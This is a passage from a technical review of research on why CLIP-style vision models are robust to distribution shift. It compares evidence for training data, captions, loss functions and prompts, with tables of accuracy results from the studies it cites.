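YFCC-15M is a subset of a Yahoo collection of 99.2 million Flickr photographs with titles, descriptions and tags. Radford and colleagues selected the 15 million images that had usable English text. Much of ImageNet also comes from Flickr, but the photographs in YFCC-15M were not chosen to fit ImageNet's categories. The set is small enough for a university group to train many models on it, but these models are much less accurate than CLIP.

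LAION-400M, released in 2021 by the non-profit organisation LAION, is the same size as CLIP's training set. LAION took images and their accompanying text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used CLIP to discard pairs that did not match well. The dataset is therefore not fully independent of OpenAI's model.

Such experiments can use models with low accuracy. Zhai and colleagues list a model from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, that was trained only on public data and reached 34.8% on ImageNet and 30.0% on ImageNetV2. The trend predicts 25.6% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so its ρ is +4.4, large enough to study what happens when one ingredient is removed.

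## Experiments separating training data from loss, language and prompts

In 2022, Fang and colleagues investigated which of the six changes had made CLIP robust. They considered all but architecture, which OpenAI had already tested. They concluded that the training distribution, meaning the kind of images in the training set, accounts for almost all of the effect. They argued by elimination, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how well each experiment isolates its factor.

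Size needed no new experiment, given the earlier subsampling results. The other four causes did.

### ImageNet photographs with their original captions

A fair test of language needs images that have both category labels and the text people originally posted with them. No large dataset had both, so Fang and colleagues built one from ImageNet.

The standard 2012 release of ImageNet doesn't record where its images came from, but the autumn 2011 release of the full database lists a web address for every image, many of them on Flickr. Fang and colleagues kept the Flickr addresses that belonged to the 1,000 competition categories. This left 642,147 images in 999 categories, because they found no Flickr images of teddy bears. They then downloaded each image's title, description and tags from Flickr.

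The researchers used a duplicate-finding program to identify which of these images were in the 2012 training set, and discarded the rest. They also removed about 14,000 images with offensive text. Some words on the profanity list, such as "organ" and "pot", also occur in innocent captions for ImageNet categories, so they checked those captions by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 images, a little over a third of the ImageNet training set.

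The Flickr captions vary widely in length, with a median of 17 words and a maximum of nearly 5,000. About 90% are mainly in English. For 94% of the images, the category's name appears somewhere in the text, most often in the tags.

### Training on captions or on labels

Fang and colleagues trained two kinds of model on these images, both with a ResNet-50 image encoder. One kind learned from the captions with CLIP's contrastive loss and then classified zero-shot. The other learned from the category labels, like an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They also trained on smaller shares of the images, which allows comparisons between models of similar ImageNet accuracy.

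| Trained on ImageNet-Captions with | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Captions and OpenAI's frozen text encoder, all images | 38.3% | 30.2% | 15.5% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
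| Labels, 60% of images | 41.2% | 33.0% | 16.7% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Category names in sentences, all images | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |

The model trained on all the captions falls between two label-trained models in ImageNet accuracy. Interpolating between those two suggests that the caption-trained model scores about one point lower than a label-trained model of equal ImageNet accuracy would on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and about two points higher on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet lead is probably not chance, because caption-trained models have a similar lead when they use fewer images. But it is small, about a fifth of the lead that OpenAI's CLIP has over ResNet-101 there, measured in logits. Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions alone do not produce CLIP's robustness holds, though it would be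 slightly too strong to say that captions have no effect on ObjectNet.

The label-trained models are a better baseline here than the usual ImageNet trend. On ImageNetV2, the label-trained model that used all the images is about three points above the logit fit of Andreassen and colleagues, possibly because ImageNet-Captions and ImageNetV2 contain only Flickr photographs, whereas ImageNet also has other sources. If so, even this modest change in the images raised an ordinary classifier above the trend, and anyone comparing the caption-trained model with that trend would have attributed this gain to language.

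Models trained on captions had lower ordinary accuracy than models trained on labels for the same images, at 31.5% against 48.7%. Part of this gap could come from the training procedure, since the caption-trained models made 32 passes through the data and the label-trained models made 90, with a different optimiser. Training on titles alone gave 26.2%, and adding descriptions and tags raised this to 31.5%. Keeping only English captions lowered it to 26.5%, about as much as removing a fifth of the images at random did.

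The comparison might also have been affected by the uneven number of images per category in ImageNet-Captions, which ranges from 7 to 961 according to *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024). Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that such imbalance biases CLIP less than ordinary classifiers, so the imbalance should have favoured the caption-trained models.

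A more serious worry is that fewer than half a million captions are too few to learn language from. OpenAI's text encoder had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and CLIP's robustness might come from that training. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with OpenAI's trained text encoder and an untrained image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6% when they kept training the text encoder and to 38.3% when they froze it. Neither model gained robustness beyond what its higher accuracy would predict, apart from the same small lead on ObjectNet. Evidently, an image encoder trained only on ImageNet photographs does not gain CLIP's robustness from being paired with CLIP's trained text encoder.

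### Whether such weak models can settle the question

OpenAI's CLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet, about twice the score of the best caption-trained model in these experiments. These models' accuracy is so low that some of the shifted test sets are poor measures of their robustness. For example, the caption-trained models recognise 3% to 5% of the sketches, so a small difference in score could mean a large difference in robustness or none.

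ImageNetV2 is more informative because its scores are well above the floor. OpenAI's CLIP is about 0.27 logits above the trend on ImageNetV2. A lead of that size would put the 31.5% model about five points ahead of a comparable label-trained model, but the 31.5% model is about one point behind. The similarly weak OpenCLIP model also shows that low accuracy need not hide the effect.

In *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) object to drawing any conclusions about accurate models from inaccurate ones. They found that trends among weak models may not continue at higher accuracy when the loss function changes, even if the dataset stays the same. Checking this required a task easy enough for models from both kinds of training to do well, so in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) reduced the problem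 to 100 ImageNet categories. They started from the largest categories in ImageNet-Captions, labelled over 50,000 more Flickr images by hand, and added images from three other collections. The full dataset, JANuS, has 2.4 million images.

On this task, label-trained ResNet-50s reached 87% to 93%. CLIP's loss gave no robustness advantage at any amount of data and a disadvantage at the larger amounts. Feuer and colleagues mostly report average accuracy under shift instead of effective robustness, so the size of that disadvantage partly reflects ordinary accuracy. The result still supports Fang and colleagues against the objection Feuer and colleagues raised, at least for 100 fairly distinct categories.

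### Removing the text from YFCC

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images rather than their captions, a model trained on varied images without captions should be about as robust. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs with English text. CLIP models trained on this set show effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues took a vision transformer that another group had pretrained on the YFCC images with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar vectors. This teaches the network visual features but not category names. To supply these names, Fang and colleagues labeled the images by searching each one's title and description for the name of an ImageNet category or a synonym. They kept only the 1,694,125 images, 11.4% of the total, whose text named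 exactly one category.

The rough labels covered 953 of the 1,000 categories, with 280,351 images in the largest and one in the smallest. The network therefore saw each category equally often during the final training, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1% in a preliminary version. Adding synonyms and stronger augmentation raised it to 35.7%. One pass through the labelled images worked best. Five passes lowered accuracy to 27.1% in the preliminary version, probably because the network began to learn the wrong labels.

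| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then word-matched labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models are equally robust given their accuracy. From one to the other, accuracy falls from 37.9% to 35.7% on ImageNet and from 19.9% to 18.8% under shift. The slope that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to averages over five shifts predicts exactly this fall under shift.

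Both are also clearly more robust than models trained on ImageNet images. The ImageNet-Captions model with OpenAI's frozen text encoder has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the YFCC CLIP model, 38.3%. Yet it averages about 16% on the four shifted sets in the table above, or 13% if ImageNet-A is included, against 19.9% for the YFCC CLIP model. These two models both learned from captions with CLIP's loss. Their image encoders have different architectures, but architecture had made little difference to CLIP's robustness, so the training images are the likely cause of the gap.

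In a conference talk on *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues arrange the main experiments as a grid of ImageNet or YFCC images, with or without language. Regardless of language, models trained on ImageNet images stay near the trend and models trained on YFCC images rise above it. The grid makes a much better argument than any of the comparisons alone because each factor changes while the other stays the same.

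### How much the YFCC result explains

The YFCC baseline still depends partly on language, because its labels come from the captions and OpenAI had already used the captions to choose the photographs in YFCC-15M. The experiment shows that a model can be about as robust as CLIP without using a text encoder or learning from full sentences, but it does not test whether this would hold if the photographs had never had captions.

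Word matching may also work less well without the image-only pretraining. When Fang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the matched images, it reached only 5.7% on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison. Feuer and colleagues (2022) had more success with a similar method. On YFCC, their classifiers trained with word-matched labels were always less robust than CLIP-style models. In one pair, each trained on about 2.2 million YFCC images, the CLIP-style model scored 16.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% under shift, while the word-matched classifier scored 15.1% and 8.4%. The classifier's lower ImageNet accuracy explains only about one point of the 2.4-point gap under shift. On two other web datasets, however, the word-matched classifiers were sometimes more robust. Whether captions beat labels drawn from them seems to depend on the dataset, and the differences are modest.

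The gain from YFCC is also much smaller than OpenAI's. In logits, the YFCC CLIP model's lead over the comparable ImageNet-Captions model is less than a third of OpenAI CLIP's lead over ResNet-101. Fang and colleagues attribute the rest to OpenAI's more varied web images, which is plausible, but they could not train on those images to check. They showed directly that changing the images can produce effective robustness, but because the other explanations failed, they only inferred that it produced nearly all of OpenAI's gain.

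A later experiment seems to confirm their result but tests it only weakly. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and the image-only method DINO on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of epochs. With a linear classifier fitted to each encoder, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Liu and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2022 study, interpret the similar scores as agreeing with it.

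But the logit fit predicts 52.9% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2, so both models lie almost exactly on the ordinary trend. Since neither has any effective robustness left, the experiment cannot show where such robustness comes from. OpenAI's CLIP also lost its lead on ImageNetV2 once it had a classifier fitted to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10's ten categories, DINO scored 86.0% and CLIP 82.8%, a lead of 3.2 points for DINO, compared with 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 itself. This gives no support to the idea that language makes image features more robust.

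Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on two billion images in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They found that image-only training can match CLIP, but they focused mainly on question answering and standard vision tasks rather than shifted test sets.

### Text descriptions at test time

CLIP also uses language when it classifies, and the wording of the category descriptions affects its accuracy. Fang and colleagues kept a trained CLIP model fixed and tested over a hundred ways of writing them. They used OpenAI's sentence templates, the category names alone, or the names surrounded by one to ten random words. The names came from OpenAI, WordNet (the lexical database that supplied ImageNet's categories) or both. They also varied the number of templates from 1 to 80 and allowed up to four synonyms per category.

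Some of these changes raised ρ, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the original model's answers with random guesses produced the same increase, so the apparent gains came from the guessing artifact rather than greater robustness.

This rules out the wording as the source of the robustness, but every version still classified images by comparing them with text. Two other experiments provide better evidence about text descriptions in general. The caption-trained ImageNet-Captions models use text descriptions but are no more robust than ordinary classifiers, apart from their small lead on ObjectNet. The YFCC baseline does not use them at test time, yet it is as robust as CLIP. Text descriptions are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for this robustness.

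The YFCC baseline also helps explain why OpenAI's CLIP lost robustness when its developers replaced the descriptions with a fitted classifier. The baseline's classifier was also fitted, but to YFCC photographs instead of ImageNet's, so CLIP's loss probably came from fitting to ImageNet rather than from dropping the descriptions.

### The contrastive loss

To test the effect of the loss, Fang and colleagues looked at networks that others had pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV. These methods resemble SimCLR but differ in how they alter and group images. The networks had little or no effective robustness.

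Masked autoencoders (MAEs) are trained on images alone and learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, without a contrastive loss. MAEs pretrained on ImageNet rose somewhat further above the trend than image-only contrastive networks, though they remained much less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues leave open why MAEs did better than the contrastive networks. The result is a small exception to the claim that only the training distribution matters, because both kinds of network saw the same ImageNet images.

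The ImageNet-Captions experiments test CLIP's own loss more directly than the contrastive methods do, because those methods compare images with other images rather than with text. The most direct test is the version in which Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a sentence like "A photo of a drake". These sentences contain the same information as the labels, so the model differs from an ordinary classifier mainly in how it was trained. It was slightly more accurate than the label-trained model on ImageNet (50.5% against 48.7%) but less accurate on every shifted test set, by four points on ImageNet-R. A model trained this way on all of ImageNet reached 76.6% and behaved like an ordinary classifier.

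These results show that contrastive loss alone is not enough to produce effective robustness, but it might still help in combination with varied images. Fang and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out, because both of their successful YFCC models used contrastive training, one with captions and the other with SimCLR, and they had no accurate YFCC model trained without it.

Feuer and colleagues filled this gap with experiments on 100 categories. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on roughly 1.2 million JANuS images with one trained on the ordinary ImageNet set, which is about the same size. Both learned from labels with the usual classification loss, not a contrastive loss. The JANuS model scored 90.8% on the reference images and 65.5% on average under shift, while the ImageNet model scored 95.6% and 50.5%. Changing the images thus lowered reference accuracy by about five points and raised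 accuracy under shift by 15. Feuer and colleagues picked the version of each JANuS model that did best under shift, which somewhat inflates its score but is unlikely to account for 15 points. The JANuS model also focused on 100 categories, while ImageNet has 1,000, but that would normally improve accuracy on the reference images too.

### What "the training distribution" leaves unexplained

The experiments support Fang and colleagues' main conclusion well. Changing the training images produced a large gain in effective robustness, while changing the loss or adding captions to the same images did not. They argue that language helps only indirectly, by making it practical to train on varied images.

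But the training distribution includes every property of the images. Nobody chose YFCC's photographs to fit ImageNet's categories, so the two collections differ in subject matter, the prominence of the main object, the number of images per category, and perhaps the number of drawings and other renditions. Fang and colleagues call the images behind CLIP's robustness more diverse, but they did not measure diversity or vary one of these properties while holding the others fixed.

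Diversity in training data may not be a single property that improves robustness to every distribution shift. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six web datasets and found that the benefit of each varied substantially across shifts, so a developer who knows only that the training distribution matters still doesn't know which images to collect.

The evidence about language is also less complete than the evidence about data, because captions may add little to ImageNet photographs. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that rich captions and the contrastive loss contribute to robustness. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP still outperformed ordinary classifiers when both were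 trained on more varied styles of image.

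## Whether captions add robustness of their own

Kempf and colleagues' result suggests that captions may help when the images are more varied than ImageNet's. The other relevant studies differ in what they compare captions with and in how they define "robustness."

### Captions against labels on the same web images

Feuer and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of ResNet-50s on identical web images. One model in each pair learned from the full captions with CLIP's loss, and the other from word-matched labels with the ordinary classification loss. CC12M, the third source in the table, is Google's collection of 12 million captioned web images. Accuracy under shift is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

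| Training images | Captions: ImageNet, under shift | Matched labels: ImageNet, under shift |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, 2.2 million | 16.5%, 7.6% | 14.8%, 6.5% |
| YFCC, 3.9 million | 23.8%, 12.0% | 20.8%, 8.0% |
| LAION, 2.6 million | 33.2%, 24.2% | 31.3%, 21.6% |
| CC12M, 2.4 million | 18.9%, 15.8% | 21.1%, 17.0% |

Part of each gap under shift comes from the gap on ImageNet. The CLIP models that Feuer and colleagues trained on 2, 4 and 15 million YFCC images give a rough idea of how the two scores rise together. By that standard, captions bring about two extra points under shift on the larger YFCC set, about one on LAION and less than one on the other two. (For the first pair, the paper's summary table gives 10.8% and 8.4% under shift, but the scores on the four test sets average only 7.6% and 6.5%.)

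The source of the images matters more than the captions. The LAION classifier, trained only on labels matched in the captions and not on the rest of the text, scores between four and five points higher under shift than the YFCC-trained CLIP models would at the same ImageNet accuracy.

Feuer and colleagues instead emphasise that classifiers can be more robust than CLIP-style models on LAION. Their classifier trained on 8 million matched images scored 34.2% on ImageNet and 28.6% under distribution shift, while a CLIP model trained on 13.7 million LAION images scored 35.1% and 25.7%. But every caption in the classifier's set mentions an ImageNet category, and most of CLIP's do not. When both were trained on the same 2.6 million images, the classifier was ahead only on sketches (25.9% against 21.7%) and was ten points behind on renditions. The selection of images probably explains much of the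 classifier's advantage.

### What decides which loss wins

All these models are weak, so Feuer and colleagues repeated the comparison on their easier task with 100 ImageNet categories. They started with 124,000 images whose labels had been checked by people, then added web images labeled only by word matching.

| Training images | Contrastive loss: reference, under shift | Classification loss: reference, under shift |
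|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 57.4%, 21.7% | 80.1%, 33.3% |
| Starting set and LAION images of the 100 categories | 58.3%, 31.7% | 81.1%, 43.8% |
| Starting set and 3.9 million YFCC images, mostly of other categories | 69.8%, 32.7% | 55.3%, 17.9% |
| LAION images alone | 40.2%, 24.4% | Learned nothing |

With clean labels for the tested categories, the classification loss gives much higher accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, but not necessarily higher effective robustness. On the slope that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, a rise from 57.4% to 80.1% on the reference set would raise accuracy under shift from 21.7% to about 39%, but the classifier reached only 33.3%. This calculation is unreliable across a gap of more than 20 points in reference accuracy, but Feuer and colleagues likewise describe contrastive models as more robust at low accuracy.

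Training images of untested categories help the contrastive model but harm the classifier. CLIP can learn something about fur or legs from a caption about an untested animal, whereas the classifier has to learn hundreds of extra categories from noisy labels. Word matching also makes the categories very uneven in size, as it did in Fang and colleagues' YFCC experiment.

Such imbalance biases CLIP less than it biases ordinary classifiers, and Wen and colleagues traced part of the difference to the form of CLIP's training task. A batch of 1,024 ImageNet-Captions images covers only about 600 of the categories, so a rare category does not compete with every common one at each step. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to choose among a random subset of categories at each step, it showed about as little bias as a CLIP model trained on category names in template sentences. Subsets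 of about 100 categories worked best.

More descriptive captions made CLIP more accurate and its performance even more balanced across classes. Language therefore improved robustness to class imbalance, which is different from accuracy under distribution shift. Part of CLIP's advantage on messy web data also comes from the form of its training task, which a classifier can use without captions.

In the 2023 follow-up, Feuer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the classification loss on 2.4 million images. It scored 92.7% on the reference images and 70.2% under shift, which they describe as comparable to a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. So a model can reach CLIP's level on 100 known categories without captions, although the developers had collected the images for those categories, and CLIP's training was not aimed at any particular set.

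### Captions against images alone

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues compared training with and without captions. They trained CLIP and the image-only method SimCLR on the same images, with the same ResNet-50 architecture and image alterations. The main remaining difference was that CLIP had to match each image to its caption, while SimCLR had to match it to an altered copy of itself.

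They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to each of 12 other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers or pets. This measures transfer, meaning how useful the learned features are for a new task, rather than effective robustness, because each classifier is fitted and tested on images from the same source.

When trained on MS-COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs of everyday scenes, CLIP averaged 57.5% on the new tasks and SimCLR averaged 56.0%. Each photograph has five captions, written by paid annotators who were told to describe its important parts. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when one of the five captions was picked at random at each training step, instead of the same one every time.

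Captions scraped from the web were less useful. With 100,000 YFCC images, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. CLIP did better than SimCLR only above about 50,000 images for COCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions (web images with filtered captions) and 500,000 for YFCC. Beyond those sizes, giving SimCLR more images did not close the gap.

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the differences to how well and how consistently the captions describe the images. People who post photos on Flickr seldom describe what is visible in them. To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers used the captioning model BLIP to write new ones for the same 100,000 YFCC images. CLIP's average rose from 34.7% to 54.8% with one new caption per image, and to 58.8% with five. This is strong evidence that the content of captions affects what CLIP learns.

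The consistency of the captions also mattered. CLIP did better on COCO with artificial captions that listed every object under a fixed name (59.2%) than with one human caption per image (57.5%). When the artificial captions used varying synonyms and left objects out, the average fell to 56.6%. Drawing from five captions per image made up for most of that drop, and human captions then did about two points better than artificial ones. Human captions evidently contain useful information beyond the objects' names, but that information is hard to learn from a single caption per image.

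### A theory of how captions could help

Xue and colleagues derive two ways in which captions and the contrastive loss could produce effective robustness.

The first applies when a category varies a lot but its usual setting does not. Cows differ in shape and colour, while the grass behind them looks much the same. A classifier trained on labels tends to rely on the grass because it is the steadier cue. A model trained with the contrastive loss also has to distinguish cow pictures from one another by their captions, so it gives more weight to features that differ between cows.

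In the simplest version of the theory, an image has two numbers. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The cue is close to +1 or −1. It nearly always matches the label in training and is unrelated to it in the test. If the captions mention everything, the score for the description of category +1 is approximately

score = 2 × core feature + 1 × cue

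The core feature has a weight of 2 because its variance, 1, adds to a base weight of 1. An image from category +1 with a misleading cue scores 2(1 + e) − 1, or 1 + 2e, where e is the random variation. This is positive whenever e is above −0.5, which happens 69% of the time. By contrast, a classifier trained on labels gives the cue at least 1.5 times the weight of the core feature.

| | Familiar data | Images with a misleading cue | Shifted data as a whole |
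|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 99% | at most 33% | at most 67% |
| Contrastive, full captions | 93% | 69% | 81% |

No model could exceed 85% on the shifted data. The contrastive model is less accurate on familiar data and more accurate under shift, so both ρ and τ are positive. But if the captions name the cow without describing it, the core feature loses its extra weight, and accuracy on images with a misleading cue falls to 50%. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference.

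The second mechanism uses information from other categories. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some pictures of wolves have bare trees in the background. If the captions mention those trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees don't always have green leaves. The label "wolf" gives a classifier no information about the trees.

Xue and colleagues prove that the contrastive model reaches 100% accuracy under shift if captions mention such background features often enough, and at most 50% if they do not. The threshold can be high. To illustrate how a label-trained classifier fails, Xue and colleagues use a cue ten times as strong as the core feature and background features at a third of their usual strength. With those values, the formula requires about 1,800 pairs of categories even if the captions mention everything. Web data may well contain that many kinds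 of object, though the figure of 1,800 depends on a very simplified model of images.

The proofs assume linear encoders, a simplified contrastive loss, and category descriptions that do not contain the misleading cue. The last assumption is reasonable for "a photo of a cow", which does not mention grass, but it makes the result depend on zero-shot classification. According to Xue and colleagues, fitting a classifier to the contrastive model's features would lose the benefit. Fang and colleagues' YFCC baseline had a fitted classifier and no text encoder, yet it was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same images, so the theory cannot fully explain robustness.

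An experiment with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds agreed with the theory. Background colour predicted the answer for 99.5% of the training images but was not predictive in the test. The captions were short codes rather than sentences, and contrastive training beat ordinary training under shift only if the codes usually identified the individual digit and not just its group (0 to 4 or 5 to 9).

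The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained models on COCO and on 297,000 images from Conceptual Captions, then tested them on six versions of ImageNet. Contrastive models were more accurate under shift than label-trained ones at the same reference accuracy, and replacing the captions with labels reduced this advantage. But for these tests the researchers trained only small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders. The result therefore cannot establish that captions created CLIP's robustness, though it may show that further training on captions preserves it better than further training on labels.

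In one test they did train CLIP from scratch, using a loss that no longer contrasted images with captions from the same category. Robustness fell, as expected under the first mechanism. They had not seen this effect in the small networks.

### Changing the captions but not the images

If the content of captions produces effective robustness, damaging the captions should move a model towards the ordinary trend. Feuer and colleagues tested this on YFCC, where CLIP with the original captions scored 32.4% on ImageNet and 17.8% under shift. Scrambling the word order gave 33.3% and 19.0%, and keeping only nouns and adjectives gave 31.0% and 17.5%. Replacing every letter with another according to a fixed cipher reduced the scores to 23.8% and 13.9%. A CLIP model trained on 3.9 million images with readable captions matched the cipher model's ImageNet accuracy but scored only 12.0% under shift, so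 the cipher lowered accuracy without lowering effective robustness.

These changes preserve much of what the captions contain, since an enciphered word still appears with the same kinds of image. Removing words is a better test of the theory. On the 100-category starting set, Feuer and colleagues deleted every word that was not part of a category name or the standard prompt. Reference accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and shifted accuracy fell from 21.7% to 17.7%, about as much as Crabbé and colleagues' slope predicts. The deleted words helped the model recognise the categories but did not make it more robust than its reference accuracy would predict.

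Better captions had a similar effect. On a set of 136,000 labelled but otherwise unfiltered images, replacing most of the Flickr text with BLIP captions and image titles raised reference accuracy from 19.7% to 28.3% and accuracy under distribution shift from 9.5% to 13.1%, again as the slope predicts. On the starting set, where the Flickr text usually names the object, BLIP captions changed neither score by more than 0.1 points.

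Later work has mostly used rewritten captions to improve models rather than to isolate their effect on robustness. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) uses a language model to write several versions of each caption, so that the text varies during training as the images do. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) combines long captions with data from image-editing instructions. Its large model beats OpenAI's CLIP by 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and 1.4 on ImageNet-Sketch, but by only 0.2 on average over five test sets, so it must score about two points lower in total on the other three, ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. The editing data could be responsible for this small gain in robustness to changes of style.

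Two papers report gains under distribution shift without separating them from gains in in-distribution accuracy. *AspectCLIP* (2026) treats each caption as one of many possible descriptions of an image and reports higher scores than earlier methods on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) reports better results on CIFAR-10.1 and on corrupted images after fine-tuning with generated captions.

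Captions can also help against other kinds of change. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that captions guided adversarial training better than category labels did, although resistance to attacks did not predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in the 2020 testbed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) added language to ordinary classifiers in two ways. Matching images to descriptions of their categories raised in-distribution accuracy more reliably, while passing image features through a frozen part of a language model seemed to help more against superficial cues. If this holds more widely, language could affect accuracy and robustness through separate mechanisms.

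### How the results fit together

Some of the disagreement comes from the categories tested. In 2023, Feuer and colleagues compared more than 650 existing models and found that contrastive models did better under shift on 100 varied ImageNet categories, but not reliably on all 1,000 categories or on 100 dog breeds. A CLIP model trained on YFCC scored 74.1% on the varied categories, 32.4% on all 1,000 and 8.6% on the dog breeds. Captions often include the word "dog" but less often the breed. Category names can also be ambiguous, since OpenAI's list for ImageNet has two categories called "missile" and two called "sunglasses".

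The amount and quality of the text also matter. ImageNet-Captions is just under the size at which Santurkar and colleagues found that YFCC captions begin to help. Fang and colleagues' negative result might therefore be partly due to too little text, although using OpenAI's trained text encoder did not change it. Their result is also consistent with Xue and colleagues' theory, which predicts little benefit from captions that rarely describe how an object looks or what else is in the picture.

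Descriptive captions clearly improve what CLIP learns, especially from unfiltered images of many categories. There is much less evidence that they raise effective robustness. On identical web images, captions raised it by at most about two points more than matched labels did, and Feuer and colleagues' changes to the text moved models along the trend rather than off it. A stronger test would be to train accurate models from scratch on varied images, some with detailed captions and others with bare category names, and compare them at equal reference accuracy.

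## Which properties of the training data carry the gain

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but did not settle which properties of those images matter. The candidates include where the images come from, how many kinds of object and visual style they show, and how often each object appears. Researchers call several of these properties "diversity", so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about whether diversity matters because they varied different properties.

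### How robustness differs by source

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models separately on six public sources: YFCC, a 15-million-image sample of LAION, CC12M, RedCaps (12 million posts from 350 Reddit forums), 15 million stock images from Shutterstock, and 5 million captioned images from Wikipedia. They varied the amount of data and the length of training to get a trend line for each source.

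On ImageNetV2, models trained on each of the six sources followed the same accuracy trend. On the other shifts the trends differed, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, CC12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. Although Wikipedia is carefully edited, training on its images did not reliably give more robustness than training on barely filtered ones.

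*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for five of these sources. The benchmark fixes the model and the training procedure, so only the data vary. Its average under distribution shift covers the five usual test sets and ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A.

| Training source | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 23.2% | 13.7% |
| RedCaps | 23.7% | 16.6% |
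| CC12M | 24.5% | 18.9% |
| Shutterstock | 22.9% | 19.1% |
| LAION sample | 27.0% | 21.5% |

The YFCC and Shutterstock models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet but more than five points apart under shift.

### Why mixing sources dilutes robustness

Nguyen and colleagues found that training on a mixture of two sources gave less robustness on each shift than training on the better source alone. When they combined 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION, the trend line fell between those of the two sources. It stayed there when they used all 30 million images, and it moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's as they changed the proportions. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave the same line as training one model on the mixture, so a developer can estimate a mixture's robustness without training on it.

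They explain this with a two-class model like that of Miller and colleagues, except that the classifier now depends on its training data. The direction that separates the classes differs between datasets, and a linear classifier learns the direction of its training source, plus an error that shrinks as the training set grows. Its accuracy on a test set is given by

probit(accuracy) = q · s · cos φ

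where q rises with the amount of training data, s measures how clearly the test set's classes stand out from the noise, and φ is the angle between the directions of the training source and the test set. With subscript 1 for the reference test set and 2 for the shifted one, q cancels out:

probit(shifted accuracy) = (s₂ cos φ₂ / s₁ cos φ₁) · probit(reference accuracy)

More data therefore moves a classifier along its line, and only a different kind of data changes the slope.

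A classifier trained on a mixture of two sources learns the average of their directions, weighted by the number of images from each. Suppose both test sets are equally noisy. Source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the reference set and 0.4 with the shifted set, for a slope of 0.5. Source B has cosines of 0.6 and 0.54, for a slope of 0.9. If both directions have the same length, an equal mixture has a slope of (0.4 + 0.54) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.67. At 80% reference accuracy, shifted accuracy is 66% for source A, 78% for source B and 71% for the mixture.

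Mixing datasets can still be worthwhile, because it may raise accuracy substantially even when it dilutes effective robustness. In Gadre and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of CC12M, RedCaps and the LAION sample reached 37.6% accuracy on ImageNet and 28.7% under distribution shift, well above any of the three alone.

### Quantity against diversity before fine-tuning

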